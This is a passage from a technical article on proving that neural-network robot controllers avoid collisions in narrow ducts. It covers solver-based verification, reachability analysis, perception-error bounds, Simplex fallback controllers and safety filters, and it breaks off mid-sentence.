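The researchers also compared policies from different stages of the same training run. In 21 cases, a DDQN policy that could not get stuck in a full circle lost this property after further training. The same happened ten times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A proof therefore applies only to the exact weights that the solver checked, and engineers who retrain a policy have to verify it again.

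A policy can pass all six tests by being overly cautious. To measure this, the researchers repeated a query with different distances to find how far away an obstacle had to be before the policy might drive towards it. One of the two surviving policies could do so at just over 42 cm, while the other never did at less than 88 cm. In a duct with frequent bends, a robot with the second policy might hardly move.

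### Whether the solver was worth using

Gradient search takes less computation than a solver to look for mistakes. It starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that brings the network's output closer to the forbidden output. Manganaris and colleagues call this falsification. Amir and colleagues ran such a search on the three collision properties. It found 1,421 violations, while the solver found 2,126, so the search missed 33%. For DDQN alone, it missed 47%.

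The comparison puts gradient search at a slight disadvantage because the search ran only once per query, starting from the middle of the input region. Running it from several starting points would probably have found more counterexamples, but failing to find any does not prove the network safe, however many times engineers run the search.

The researchers also ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and report that those the solver had rejected did collide or get stuck. This shows that some of the counterexamples are real, but we can't tell what share, because the researchers published a video without saying how many policies they tested or how many runs they did.

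In the follow-up *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022), Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues tested whether training can make policies easier to prove correct. They wrote three rules against wasteful behavior: no turning back and forth, no turning by more than 180 degrees, and no turning away from a target with a clear path ahead. They then used constrained reinforcement learning to limit the number of violations. The networks had two layers of 32 neurons each, and the solver had up to 36 hours per query.

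The solver could not prove that any of the 60 policies trained without the rules obeyed any of them. Of 60 trained with the rules, it proved that 38 never turned back and forth, 41 never turned too far and 34 never turned away from a clear path. In simulation, turning back and forth had fallen from about 13 times per run to almost none, but the solver still found counterexamples for 22 of these 60 policies. The paper's introduction claims that the method produces agents that are safe in any environment, but the results do not support this. None of the three rules concerns collisions, and for many policies the solver either found a violation or reached no answer.

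### Counterexamples that no room produces

A counterexample for the Turtlebot is a list of nine numbers, which may never occur together in a real place. If they don't, the solver has rejected a policy for a mistake it would never make in practice. Amir and colleagues reply that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles and therefore any set of readings. This is true for a single moment on an open floor, because someone could place a thin post in each beam at the required distance.

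In a straight, empty duct they are wrong, and a short calculation shows by how much. Since nothing sticks out from the walls, the middle beam must reach at least as far as the straight line between the two points that its neighbours hit. If the neighbours read r₁ and r₂, that line crosses the middle beam at a distance of

√3 · r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

The first collision query requires the middle beam to read at most 18.5 cm and its neighbours at least 20 cm. An empty duct can produce such readings only if both neighbours read less than about 23 cm. The query allows the neighbours to read up to one metre, so an empty duct cannot produce most of the readings in its input region.

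An engineer could add this condition to P and repeat the query, and some policies that failed the original query would probably pass. But a broken bracket in the duct produces the readings that the condition excludes, and so can dust or a failing sensor. Each exclusion is an assumption about the operating domain and needs its own evidence. Examining the counterexamples before excluding any readings is safer. A counterexample reveals a real fault if the engineer can reproduce it with posts on a laboratory floor and the robot hits them. If the readings contradict each other, the engineer has a specific reason to exclude them.

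Contradictory readings are more of a problem for policies that receive processed inputs. For example, the drone trained to fly through curved tubes receives the distance to the nearest wall and the difference between left and right, both computed from the same laser scans. A query that let every input vary independently would include many combinations that no tube, post or dust cloud could produce.

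If a property is proved for every reading in a region, it also holds for the readings there that can really occur, so including impossible readings does not invalidate the proof. It can cause false alarms, because a counterexample may be a reading that never occurs. Even a real counterexample does not show how often the mistake happens. The robot may encounter such readings only once in a million steps, and estimating that frequency requires statistical testing.

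### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the stated region of inputs, and the region in this study excludes most confined spaces. Every beam except the one that detects the obstacle must read at least 20 cm, including the beams pointing hard left and hard right. A robot driving along a duct less than 40 cm wide always has a wall within 20 cm on at least one side, so the collision proofs do not apply to it, even for the two policies that passed every test. Engineers could run the solver on narrower spaces, but they would have to decide what the robot should do where it has no room to turn.

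A proof also cannot make up for missing observations. The robot can drive into a table leg that sits between two sensor beams, and the solver will still find no violation, because the network's output is correct for the readings it received.

The queries also cover a limited number of steps. A policy that never drives forward with an obstacle 18.5 cm away may still steer itself into a dead end that it cannot leave. The loop queries cover up to 12 turns but assume that the robot turns by exactly 30 degrees each time. On a dusty floor the wheels slip, so successive readings would not match the sliding window. A real robot might then escape from a loop that the solver found, or get stuck in one that the solver had ruled out.

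The solver also counted a collision only if the score for driving forward exceeded the scores for both turns by a set margin. The three algorithms' scores have different ranges, so to compare them fairly, the researchers set each margin to exceed 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best scores in ordinary runs. The robot, however, takes the action with the highest score however small the gap. The 752 failures are therefore real violations by a strict standard, but the 28 policies that passed could still drive into an obstacle when driving forward scores highest by a smaller margin. To prove that they never do, the researchers would have to repeat the queries with a margin of zero.

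### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition compares solvers on the same queries and on computers of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 regular sets of benchmarks and nine extra ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools took part, with 24 regular sets and six extra ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries, or 94%.

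The set closest to the Turtlebot's network is ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid each other. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. Early solvers took between seconds and days per query and left some unanswered. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries within a limit of about two minutes per query. Single-step questions about a policy with a few range sensors are therefore practical to answer, even for networks several times larger than the Turtlebot's.

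Image networks remain harder to verify. On a benchmark set whose networks take 3,072 inputs, the best tool answered 80% of the queries, each about tiny changes to one picture. On another set, whose designer deliberately chose difficult queries, the best tool answered 63%. These percentages exaggerate the difficulty, because the designers left out many easy cases. For the networks used in the difficult set, α,β-CROWN had answered 95% of 60,000 queries with up to 1,000 seconds for each.

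Ladner and colleagues also report on cersyve, a set of 12 queries about networks that each combine a controller, a model of the system's motion and a learned function that marks out a safe set. Each query tests whether this function is valid over the whole range of states. Three tools answered all 12, but the systems had only two to six inputs.

Solvers can give wrong answers. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT came fourth with 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One set of problems therefore contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want solvers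 to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would help anyone relying on a solver's proof in a safety case.

A network that narrowly passes a query may still fail on the robot, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic while the robot's computer rounds its results. The 2026 rules treat a counterexample as conclusive only if it violates the property when a standard program runs the network, with no tolerance for error. An engineer can guard against rounding by requiring a small safety margin in the output. This counts near misses as violations, the opposite of what the margin in the Turtlebot study does.

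### Policies with memory

The Turtlebot's policy uses only the current reading, but robots with few sensors often need past readings too. The simplest way to include them is to feed the last several readings into an ordinary network, which for a solver only means more inputs. One competition set contains networks with 400 to 800 inputs that estimate the wear of aircraft parts from a series of sensor readings, and seven tools answered all 62 queries. However, many of these queries let only 2 to 16 of the inputs vary, which makes them much easier than a query that covers every possible history of readings.

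A recurrent network instead carries a list of numbers, its memory, from one step to the next and updates it with each reading. To verify the network over k steps, a solver can treat it as k copies in a row, as in the 12-step loop queries. The engineer also has to state which memory contents are possible at the start. The proof misses real situations if this range is too narrow, but if it is too wide, the solver may find counterexamples that depend on memory contents the robot could never have. The engineer could also look for a range that the memory can never leave, whatever the robot senses, and prove the property for that whole range. This would cover any number of steps, but such a range is difficult to find.

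The developers of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV all state that their tools can handle recurrent networks. The overview of the 2026 benchmarks lists no recurrent networks, so the competition does not measure how well the tools handle them. The four-legged robot that learned to walk through narrow tunnels combines both difficulties, large inputs and memory. Each of its depth images has 3,072 values, as many as the colour pictures on which the best solver answered 80% of queries, and its policy also retains information from earlier images.

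## Proving properties of the robot in its surroundings

A proof about the Turtlebot's network alone cannot rule out a collision with a table leg between two sensor beams. To prove that the robot does not collide, an engineer also needs models of how the robot moves, what its sensors read in each state, and where the walls and obstacles are. If the model of the surroundings included the table leg, the proof would correctly fail.

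### From one box to the next

Together, the network and the three models form a closed loop. The state determines the readings, the readings determine the action, and the action leads to the next state:

next state = f(s, π(g(s, m)), d)

Here s is the state, m the surroundings, g the sensor model, π the policy, f the motion model and d any disturbance. The formula accounts for aliasing, because two states with the same sensor reading get the same action. If that action causes a collision from either state, the proof fails.

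The reachable set contains every state the robot can reach from given starting states within a given time. If none of these states is a collision, the robot is safe for that time. The exact set is usually too hard to calculate, so engineers calculate an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain it. The simplest kind is a box, which gives a range for each number in the state.

Suppose a drone 30 cm wide flies along a straight duct 60 cm wide. Let y be its distance to the left of the centre line in centimetres, so it touches a wall when y reaches 15 or −15. Two sensors at its centre measure the distances to the left and right walls. At each step, the policy moves the drone to the left by

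u = 0.1 × (left reading − right reading)

A learned policy would have a network in place of this formula, and a solver would calculate the range of its outputs. If the drone starts within 10 cm of the centre line, one step of the calculation looks like this:

- The position y lies between −10 and 10.
- The left reading is 30 − y and the right reading is 30 + y, so both lie between 20 and 40.
- The difference between them lies between −20 and 20, so u lies between −2 and 2.
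- The next position, y + u, lies between −12 and 12.

In reality, the drone gets closer to the centre. Substituting the readings into the policy gives u = −0.2y, so each step reduces its distance from the centre line by 20%. The box grows because the calculation treats position and action as independent. It combines the leftmost position with a move to the left, which the policy never makes there. Each new box starts from the previous one, so the error builds up:

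| Step | Furthest the drone can really be from the centre | Furthest according to the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 8 cm | 12 cm |
| 2 | 6.4 cm | 14.4 cm |
| 3 | 5.1 cm | 17.3 cm |

At the third step the box reaches past the walls, and the proof fails although the drone is safe.

Splitting the box at the centre line solves the problem. If y lies between 0 and 10, the left reading lies between 20 and 30 and the right reading between 30 and 40. The action u then lies between −2 and 0, and the next position between −2 and 10. The other half is a mirror image. Every next position is inside the original box, so the argument can be repeated and the proof covers any number of steps. If each reading can be wrong by 1 cm, the next positions computed from the two halves reach 10.2 cm, which is outside the box, and the proof fails again. Splitting the box into four equal pieces fixes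 this.

Splitting the range into four pieces takes little computation when the state is a single number. For a drone described by 12 numbers, splitting each range into four would produce almost 17 million pieces. The alternative is to carry the relation u = −0.2y through the calculation. This is harder with a neural network, because its formula changes whenever a neuron switches on or off.

### Dividing a map by what the beams hit

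Readings are simple in a straight duct, but near a corner a beam can jump from a close surface to a distant one when the robot moves by a millimetre. *Formal verification of neural network controlled autonomous systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2019) handles these jumps by dividing a known workspace into regions. Within a region, each beam hits the same straight edge wherever the robot stands, so the coordinates of the point it hits are a linear function of the robot's position. A solver can handle this function together with the network. To find the regions, the method draws lines from each corner of the workspace and its obstacles, backwards along the beam directions, until they meet a surface. These lines mark where a beam switches from one edge to another.

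The method then works out which moves between regions are possible. It first assumes that the robot can get from any region to any other. For each pair, a solver checks whether the sensor readings at some position in the first region lead to an action that takes the robot into the second. If not, the method deletes that move. It marks every region that contains an obstacle as unsafe, then every region with a possible move into an unsafe one, and continues until it finds no more. A robot that starts in one of the remaining regions never collides, however long it runs. Some regions marked unsafe may be safe, because the method marks a whole region unsafe even if the robot can reach an unsafe region from only one position in it.

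Sun and colleagues obtained 137 regions in less than 0.03 seconds with 12 corners and eight beams, and 142,487 regions in 87 seconds with 298 beams. Finding the regions is quick, but the solver may have to examine every ordered pair of them, which is about 18,600 pairs with eight beams and 20 billion with 298. The researchers reduce this work by first grouping regions according to a few of the beams and ruling out moves to a whole group at once. Using fewer beams makes the proof easier, although it gives the robot less information.

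The network also became easier to analyse within a region. In a network with 32 neurons, as many as in the Turtlebot's middle layers, only 11 of the 4.3 billion on-off combinations could occur in the region tested. Networks with one middle layer and a couple of hundred neurons took less than four minutes per region to analyse. The number of layers affected the analysis time more than the number of neurons did. Two layers of 50 neurons took about ten times as long as one layer of 100.

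The proof assumes error-free readings and an exact, flat map with straight edges. It treats the robot as a point that moves according to a linear rule and always faces the same way. A drone can hold its heading, but the Turtlebot steers by turning, which changes the direction of every beam.

### Limiting the violations that remain

A proof can fail because the policy does collide from some states or because the boxes used to bound the robot's next state are too coarse to show that it doesn't. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) accept that some violations may remain and train the network to keep them small. Their simulated robot is a rectangle that has to move between two rooms joined by a corridor. They first trained the network to imitate 500 collision-free paths from a planning program. They then divided the robot's possible positions and headings into cells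 and calculated a box for each cell containing every state the robot could reach from it in one step. Wherever a box extended beyond the safe states, they added a training penalty that grew with the excess.

After each round of training, the method split the cells whose boxes extended too far and merged cells that needed less detail. For the largest network, it needed about 7,000 cells, compared with 14,000 if equally small cells had been used everywhere.

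The researchers trained three networks for 50 rounds each. The volume of the boxes outside the safe states fell by 85% for the most successful network, 54% for the same type of network trained with coarser cells, and 31% for a network with one fewer layer. The number of cells with a possible violation fell by only 32%, 15% and 10%, respectively. Possible violations became much smaller but remained in many places. Part of the improvement may come from tighter boxes rather than safer movement, because the penalty applies to the calculated boxes.

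Such a bound is useful if the robot can tolerate light contact, for example with a rubber bumper. However, a small volume does not guarantee a light touch, since a narrow overlap can still be deep. The calculation also covers one step at a time and lets the robot overlap the wall, whereas a real robot might bounce off or jam. Vlantis and colleagues give the network the robot's exact position and heading, so their proof contains no sensor model. With few sensors, uncertainty about position would make every box larger.

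### Treating perception errors as an adversary

RoVer-CoRe, the method that Lin and colleagues published in November 2025, is designed for robots whose estimate of their own state is wrong. It assumes that the robot estimates its state as s + e, where the error e stays within a known bound. The method joins the controller, sensor and estimator into one closed loop:

rate of change of the state = f(s, π(s + e), d)

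The controller is fixed, so the only free inputs are the disturbance d and the error e. RoVer-CoRe treats both as adversaries, which means that it gives them whatever allowed values bring the robot closest to failure. It then calculates the value function, the smallest safety margin that will occur, but with the controller's own action in place of the best possible one:

H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(s, π(s + e), d)

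A computer can find this minimum exactly for a simple controller, but usually not for a neural network. For a neural network, a solver instead calculates the lowest and highest action the network could take for any allowed error, and RoVer-CoRe assumes that every action in that range is possible. This may label safe states as unsafe, but it does not miss any action the network could take.

The first test was on the aircraft that uses a camera to stay on its runway. It travels at 5 metres per second and must remain within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. One network estimates its sideways position and heading, and a formula with two adjustable constants turns these estimates into a steering command. Each value function took at most two seconds to calculate on a grid of about a million points. The proof held when the error bounds covered 99.68% of the test errors but failed when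 they were widened to cover 99.7%, so a proof can depend on a few rare, large errors.

The researchers used the method to find constants that were safe at 99.7%. They could also see why other choices failed. When the aircraft responded strongly to sideways position, errors in estimating that position made it overcorrect and leave the runway. When it responded strongly to heading, it drifted off course while estimating that it was aligned with the centreline.

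In the second test, the rover drives in the dark at 1 metre per second. Its position error grows, and its heading error can also grow by about one degree per second. Switching on the headlights resets both errors but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues tested a controller that plans several moves ahead and a network trained to imitate it. The solver took about 30 minutes to bound the network's actions on a grid of 100 million combinations of state and time, and computing the value function then took 20 seconds. The network had a larger unsafe set than the planner, partly because it imitated the planner imperfectly and partly because the solver's bounds were loose.

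From these results, the researchers calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state. The rover turns on its lights before the growing error could take it into a state where it would collide even if it knew its exact position. With this rule, it avoided the collisions that had occurred without lights. A duct robot could use the same calculation to decide how far to travel before measuring its position again, if the duct has a joint or marker that allows the measurement.

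### Why the unsafe set can be too large

RoVer-CoRe's developers compared it with NNV, an established tool that passes sets of states from one step to the next. Both tools calculated the states from which a rover steered by a neural network could hit a single round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. The position error could be up to half a metre in each direction.

| Time allowed for a collision | Unsafe set, RoVer-CoRe | Unsafe set, NNV | Ratio |
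|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

The sizes are in square metres times radians, since the set includes headings. At 2.5 seconds, NNV marked as unsafe 29% of all the states considered, compared with RoVer-CoRe's 9%. NNV enclosed the set in a box after every step. Each box added corners that the robot could not reach, and the next step started from those corners too. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. RoVer-CoRe avoids it by calculating the value function at fixed grid points instead of carrying a set forward.

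NNV can also follow the sets without enclosing them in boxes. This reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0, but the number of sets grew so fast that going further was impractical. The standard NNV calculation took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while RoVer-CoRe took less than half a minute on a graphics processor. The comparison covers only one network and one obstacle, and a grid also has numerical errors, so it needs a small safety margin. Still, the difference matters in a duct, because if each wall has an unsafe zone three times too wide, the two zones may meet in the middle and leave no state that the engineer can prove safe.

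RoVer-CoRe checks a fixed controller, so it cannot show whether a different controller would be safe with the same sensors. Its error bound must cover the largest error anywhere. If a robot usually estimates its position to within 5 cm but can mistake one duct joint for an identical one 2 metres away, the bound must be at least 2 metres everywhere. The Turtlebot's policy does not fit the tested version of the method, because it acts directly on range readings without estimating a position. Both test cases had only three state variables, and the grid quickly becomes too large with more.

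### Proofs for robots that steer by camera

For a robot with a camera, the sensor model has to produce an image for every state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for a simulated car that must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the brakes 20 times per second. A small network replaces the camera and generates an image from the car's state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting. Each quantity has a stated range, so an engineer can tell which conditions the proof covers.

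They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. For each cell, their program first ran simulations to look for a failure, because this took the least computation. If it found none, it calculated boxes forwards from the start, then analysed several steps at once, and finally worked backwards from the collision. The table compares the results with those of the best earlier method. Both methods used the same older image model for grey images, and the new method used the new model for colour.

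| Method and images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, grey | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 hours |
| New method, grey | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 hours |
| New method, colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 hours |

The times are hours on a graphics processor, though the earlier researchers did not specify their hardware. A cell counts as a failure if the car fails from any state in it, and in some of these states the car may already be too close to stop. Working backwards proved 3,774 of the grey cells safe, more than any other step. Almost all the undecided colour cells were still waiting for analysis, and the researchers estimate that analysing the full set would take about 3,600 hours, even though the state has only two numbers, distance and speed.

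The colour result also depended on replacing the original distance-estimating network with one that was easier to verify. In about ten hours of computing, the program proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and ten with one of the original size. However, the larger network was more accurate, with an average error of 17 cm compared with 38 cm for the simpler one. An engineer may therefore have to choose between more accurate distance estimates and easier safety proofs.

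*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a simpler camera model that generates only one image for each state. Akinwande and colleagues object that such models leave out changes in conditions such as lighting. Their model includes these changes, but they trained it on simulated images and have not proved that it matches a real camera. They measured how closely its images resembled test images on average, whereas the proof requires that the model be able to generate every real image. For a duct robot, they could add the amount of dust as another quantity with a stated range, but they would need images showing how dust affects the camera.

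### A mapped duct with debris in it

The researchers behind all these proofs worked in simulation, where the surroundings match the model by design. In a real duct, a proof rests on a premise that no solver can check. Let M be the set of surroundings that the model covers. The argument is then

proved: for every m in M, the robot does not collide

assumed: the real surroundings are in M

Suppose 8 cm of debris has built up along part of the left wall of the 60 cm duct since it was mapped. The proof for the clean duct does not cover this change. It allows the drone to fly up to 10 cm left of the centre line, where its side is only 5 cm from the clean wall. A drone in that position would hit the debris. The debris also shortens the left reading by 8 cm, which makes the policy steer right. This would help, but the side sensors detect the debris only after the drone's nose has reached it.

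The drone might still get through, because it has usually moved closer to the centre by then. To find out whether it always gets through, the engineer has to repeat the proof with the debris included. Doing this for every new map is impractical if the robot's job is to find out what is in the duct.

#### Proving a whole family of ducts

An engineer can instead prove safety for many possible ducts at once by making the debris a variable. Let its thickness be t₁ on the left wall and t₂ on the right, and let both change freely along the duct. With exact readings, the drone's next position is

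next y = 0.8y − 0.1(t₁ − t₂)

If the debris on each wall is less than 5 cm thick, a drone that starts within 10 cm of the centre line is within 8.5 cm of it after one step. The drone can touch the debris only if it is more than 10 cm from the centre line, so it never does. This proof covers every arrangement of debris up to that thickness, including debris on both walls.

Allowing more debris leaves less room for the drone. With layers up to 8 cm thick, the proof works only if the drone starts less than 7 cm from the centre line. With layers of more than 10 cm, the proof fails for every starting range.

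The calculation quickly takes much longer as obstacles become more complicated. A bracket might need four numbers to describe its position, height, length and width. With 100 values for each, RoVer-CoRe would have to run 100 million times, which would take more than six years on one graphics processor at two seconds per run. Using ten values for each would take less than six hours, but the proof would not cover brackets with values in between. In the method of Sun and colleagues, a wall's position would be easier to vary than its angle, because moving the wall parallel to itself would keep the formulas linear and rotating it would not.

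The family must also include everything the robot might meet. If a panel is missing from the right wall, the right sensor might read 100 cm. The policy would then move the drone 6 to 8 cm towards the opening in one step, which could carry it into the edge of the hole. A proof that covers only intact walls, with any thickness of debris, does not rule this out.

#### Checking the assumptions during operation

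The other answer is to state the assumption and have the robot check it while it flies. In the example, the left and right readings should add up to 60 cm minus the thickness of any debris. If both debris layers are thinner than 5 cm, the sum must be more than 50 cm and no more than 60 cm. When the sum falls outside this range, the proof no longer applies and a fallback controller must take over. With the panel missing, the sum would be at least 120 cm, so the check would fail at once.

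The check would not detect the 8 cm layer on the left wall, because the readings would add up to 52 cm, the same as with a harmless 4 cm layer on each wall. Aliasing can therefore hide a broken assumption from the check as well as a hazard from the policy. Raising the lower limit to 55 cm would solve this, because neither layer could then be thicker than 5 cm. But the drone would also hand over control whenever it met the two harmless layers.

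The rover's headlight rule similarly keeps an assumption true by limiting how long the position error can grow. However, the rover relies on an assumed growth rate instead of measuring the error, so if its position estimate degrades faster than expected, the rover has no warning that the proof no longer applies.

The drone's side sensors also detect the debris too late. If the drone is 30 cm long and the sensors are in the middle, they reach the debris 15 cm after its nose does. To check the assumption in time, it needs a sensor that measures the passage far enough ahead for the fallback controller to stop the drone or turn it aside.

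## Monitors and fallback controllers during operation

A drone whose safety proof covers only a clean duct needs a way to react when it meets debris. A monitor is a program that checks a running robot for danger or broken assumptions. A fallback controller is a simple, separately checked controller that takes over from the robot's neural network when the monitor raises an alarm. Together they can keep a robot safe even without any proof about the network, but in a confined space they may also prevent the robot from doing its job.

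### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, has an untrusted controller that performs the task, a fallback controller, and a rule for switching between them. Here the untrusted controller is the learned policy. The rule runs once per decision period, for example every half second, and chooses which controller operates the robot until the next check.

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the robot out of harm from there. The policy may stay in control only if the robot is certain to remain in recoverable states until the next check, whatever the policy does.

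Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 m/s² and checks the switching rule every 0.1 seconds. The fallback controller needs 25 cm to stop the robot. The robot could travel another 10 cm under the learned policy before the next check, so the rule has to switch to the fallback controller by the time the wall is 35 cm away.

Because the rule accounts for any action the policy might take, engineers can retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof, whereas a solver's proof applies only to the exact weights it checked. The disadvantage is that the rule also guards against actions a well-trained policy might never take, such as a sudden swerve into the wall.

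### Eight sensors with gaps between them

*Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information about the Environment* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2015) applies Simplex to a small wheeled robot with blind spots. The robot has eight evenly spaced range sensors, each covering a 10-degree cone out to 80 cm, with a 35-degree gap between neighboring cones.

The fallback controller stops the robot. The robot's top speed is 28 cm/s and the decision period is 0.5 seconds, so the policy could move it up to 14 cm in any direction before the next check. The area within 14 cm of the robot, called the safety disk, must therefore be free of obstacles. The sensors cannot cover the whole disk, so the switching rule also relies on what engineers know about the shape of the obstacles.

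Two neighbouring cones and the gap between them span 10 + 35 + 10 = 55 degrees. Suppose both sensors detect the same obstacle, one at point A and the other at point B. A corner of the obstacle could stick out towards the robot in the gap. If every corner has an internal angle of at least α, then the angle between A and B, seen from the tip of that corner, is at least α. The points from which A and B appear exactly α apart form two circular arcs through A and B, so the hidden tip must lie on or inside these arcs. The rule checks whether the arc on the robot's side reaches the safety disk:

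radius of the arc: r = AB / (2 sin α)

stop if: distance from the robot to the centre of the arc ≤ r + 14 cm

From the robot's position, A and B can appear 55 degrees apart. If corners could be that sharp, this position would lie inside the arcs and the rule would always stop the robot. The method therefore works only if all corners are wider than 55 degrees.

When only one sensor detects an obstacle, the rule uses a fixed threshold. Engineers can calculate it in advance by assuming that the neighbouring sensor has just missed the obstacle, at a distance equal to the shortest edge that any obstacle has. For obstacles with corners of at least 70 degrees and edges of at least 80 cm, the paper's equations give a threshold of about 53 cm.

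Phan and colleagues simulated the worst position of a 70-degree corner for each of two cases. In one run, a single sensor detected the obstacle, whose other edge narrowly missed the next sensor's cone. In the other, the corner pointed into a gap and both neighbouring sensors detected its sides. Both times the robot stopped just before the corner would have entered the safety disk, so the rule reacted in time but not needlessly early. These runs confirm the geometry but do not test the assumptions, which the simulated obstacles satisfied by design.

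The proof treats the robot as a point that stops instantly, ignores computing time, and assumes that obstacles are stationary and have straight edges. The researchers expect to relax the assumptions about the robot. For example, braking at 2 m/s² would add only 2 cm to the 14 cm. The minimum edge length is harder to relax. At full speed and with 70-degree corners, the equations require edges at least 62 cm long. Warehouse shelving can have edges that long, but a table leg or a bracket in a duct is too small.

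The researchers also suggest the method for robots that have lost a sensor. If one of the eight fails, its two neighbours are 90 degrees apart and their cones span 100 degrees, so the guarantee no longer covers even right-angled corners. With only two sensors left, no corner is wide enough for the guarantee to hold.

### The same rule in a corridor

In this example, the robot is in the middle of a straight corridor, a distance h from each wall. Two neighbouring sensors point 22.5 degrees to either side of the nearest point on one wall.

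- The outer edges of the two cones are 27.5 degrees from the perpendicular, so they meet the wall h × tan 27.5° = 0.52h to either side of the nearest point.
- A 70-degree corner whose sides pass through these two points would have its tip 0.52h / tan 35° = 0.74h from the wall.
- That leaves 0.26h between the tip and the robot.
- At full speed this gap must exceed 14 cm, so h must be more than 54.6 cm and the corridor more than 109 cm wide.

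If the robot instead faces along the corridor, with one sensor pointing straight at each wall, the single-sensor threshold applies. A robot moving at full speed then stops in any corridor narrower than about 107 cm, even though the walls are almost four times as far away as it could travel before the next check. It has to stop because a flat wall and a sharp corner could produce the same readings. Since the readings do not change while the robot stands still, it never gets permission to move again.

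In a corridor 40 cm wide, h is 20 cm and the gap is 5.1 cm, which allows a speed of about 10 cm/s. Checking twice as often would allow 20 cm/s. Knowing that no corner is sharper than 90 degrees would allow almost the same speed, and would also lower the full-speed limit from 109 to 58 cm. The rule assumes that the sensors report the farthest surface in their cones. If they reliably reported the nearest, the limit would fall to about 50 cm.

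These figures are for a robot the size of a point. A real robot whose body extends more than 5.1 cm from its sensors would have no permitted speed in the 40 cm corridor, as long as 70-degree corners remain possible. The guarantee also doesn't cover a robot that has turned by 22.5 degrees in this corridor, because the two sensors nearest the corridor's axis then detect opposite walls, and the proof assumes that neighbouring sensors detect the same obstacle. The rule is sound where its assumptions hold, but it doesn't allow the robot to do the task at useful speeds.

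### Correcting the action instead of taking over

A safety filter can be less restrictive because it checks the policy's proposed action. In the corridor, it could let the robot drive along the middle and block only a turn towards the wall, as long as the robot holds the approved action until the next check. A filter based on a barrier function still needs a fallback controller for when it allows no action, for example when the position error is large in a narrow duct.

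Zhang and colleagues' SaferPath corrects whole paths for camera-guided robots. One network proposes a path from colour images, and another estimates depth from the same images. A program uses the depth to mark where the robot can drive, then stretches or shrinks the proposed path lengthways and sideways until the path is clear across the robot's full width.

The researchers tested it in simulated narrow corridors with three existing policies, called GNM, ViNT and NoMaD, and repeated each test 50 times.

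| Policy | Reached the goal alone | Reached it with SaferPath | Collisions per run alone | Collisions with SaferPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0% | 76% | 4.36 | 0.42 |
| ViNT | 0% | 80% | 4.04 | 0.16 |
| NoMaD | 0% | 54% | 4.10 | 0.52 |

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't guarantee collision-free runs. The best combination still averaged about one collision every six runs, and a run could count as a success despite a collision. Much of the benefit came from stopping when no safe path existed. Without that stop, the ViNT version averaged 1.14 collisions per run instead of 0.16. Zhang and colleagues don't give the width of the corridors, so it is unclear how the results would carry over to a robot that nearly fills a duct. They acknowledge that the robot may hit obstacles outside the camera's view.

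### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A filter can catch nearly every dangerous action by rejecting almost everything, so its miss rate means little without the rate at which it rejects safe actions. Mootz and colleagues measured both in their maze with the ball and the block. They adjusted each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, counted how many safe ones it rejected, and then repeated the count at 0.2%.

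| What the filter receives | Safe actions refused at 2% missed | At 0.2% missed |
|---|---|---|
| Position and speed of the ball only | 56% | 84% |
| Original world model | 30% | 67% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 64% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 28% |
| Full state, including the block's position | 26% | 60% |

The filter that receives only position and speed has no information about the block, so it must refuse actions wherever a block might be. It refuses more than half of all safe actions, which roughly indicates how much poor sensing restricts the robot. The filter with the full state has all the relevant information but refuses more than the one with the separate encoder, so the refusal rate also depends on how well the filter has learned to use its input. None of these figures is therefore the best possible.

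When a planner steered the ball and the fallback controller was a brake, the filter's refusals often ended the run. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the goals that were not behind the block. With the filter on the original world model, it reached 39% and stopped short of the other 61%. With the separate encoder, it again reached 72% and stopped short of 22%, but it touched a wall in 6% of all runs instead of 1%. In a pipe, someone would have to retrieve the robot after each run that stopped short.

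Mootz and colleagues set the 2% limit using random actions, but a planner that heads for a goal may propose different kinds of dangerous actions. They leave the extension to planned actions for future work.

### Checking that the robot still obeys its model

A switching rule relies on a model of how the robot moves. A verified sandbox is a monitor generated from a safety proof, and it checks during operation whether the robot still behaves as the proof assumes. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, explain the idea with a robot driving straight towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V, and at most T seconds pass between checks:

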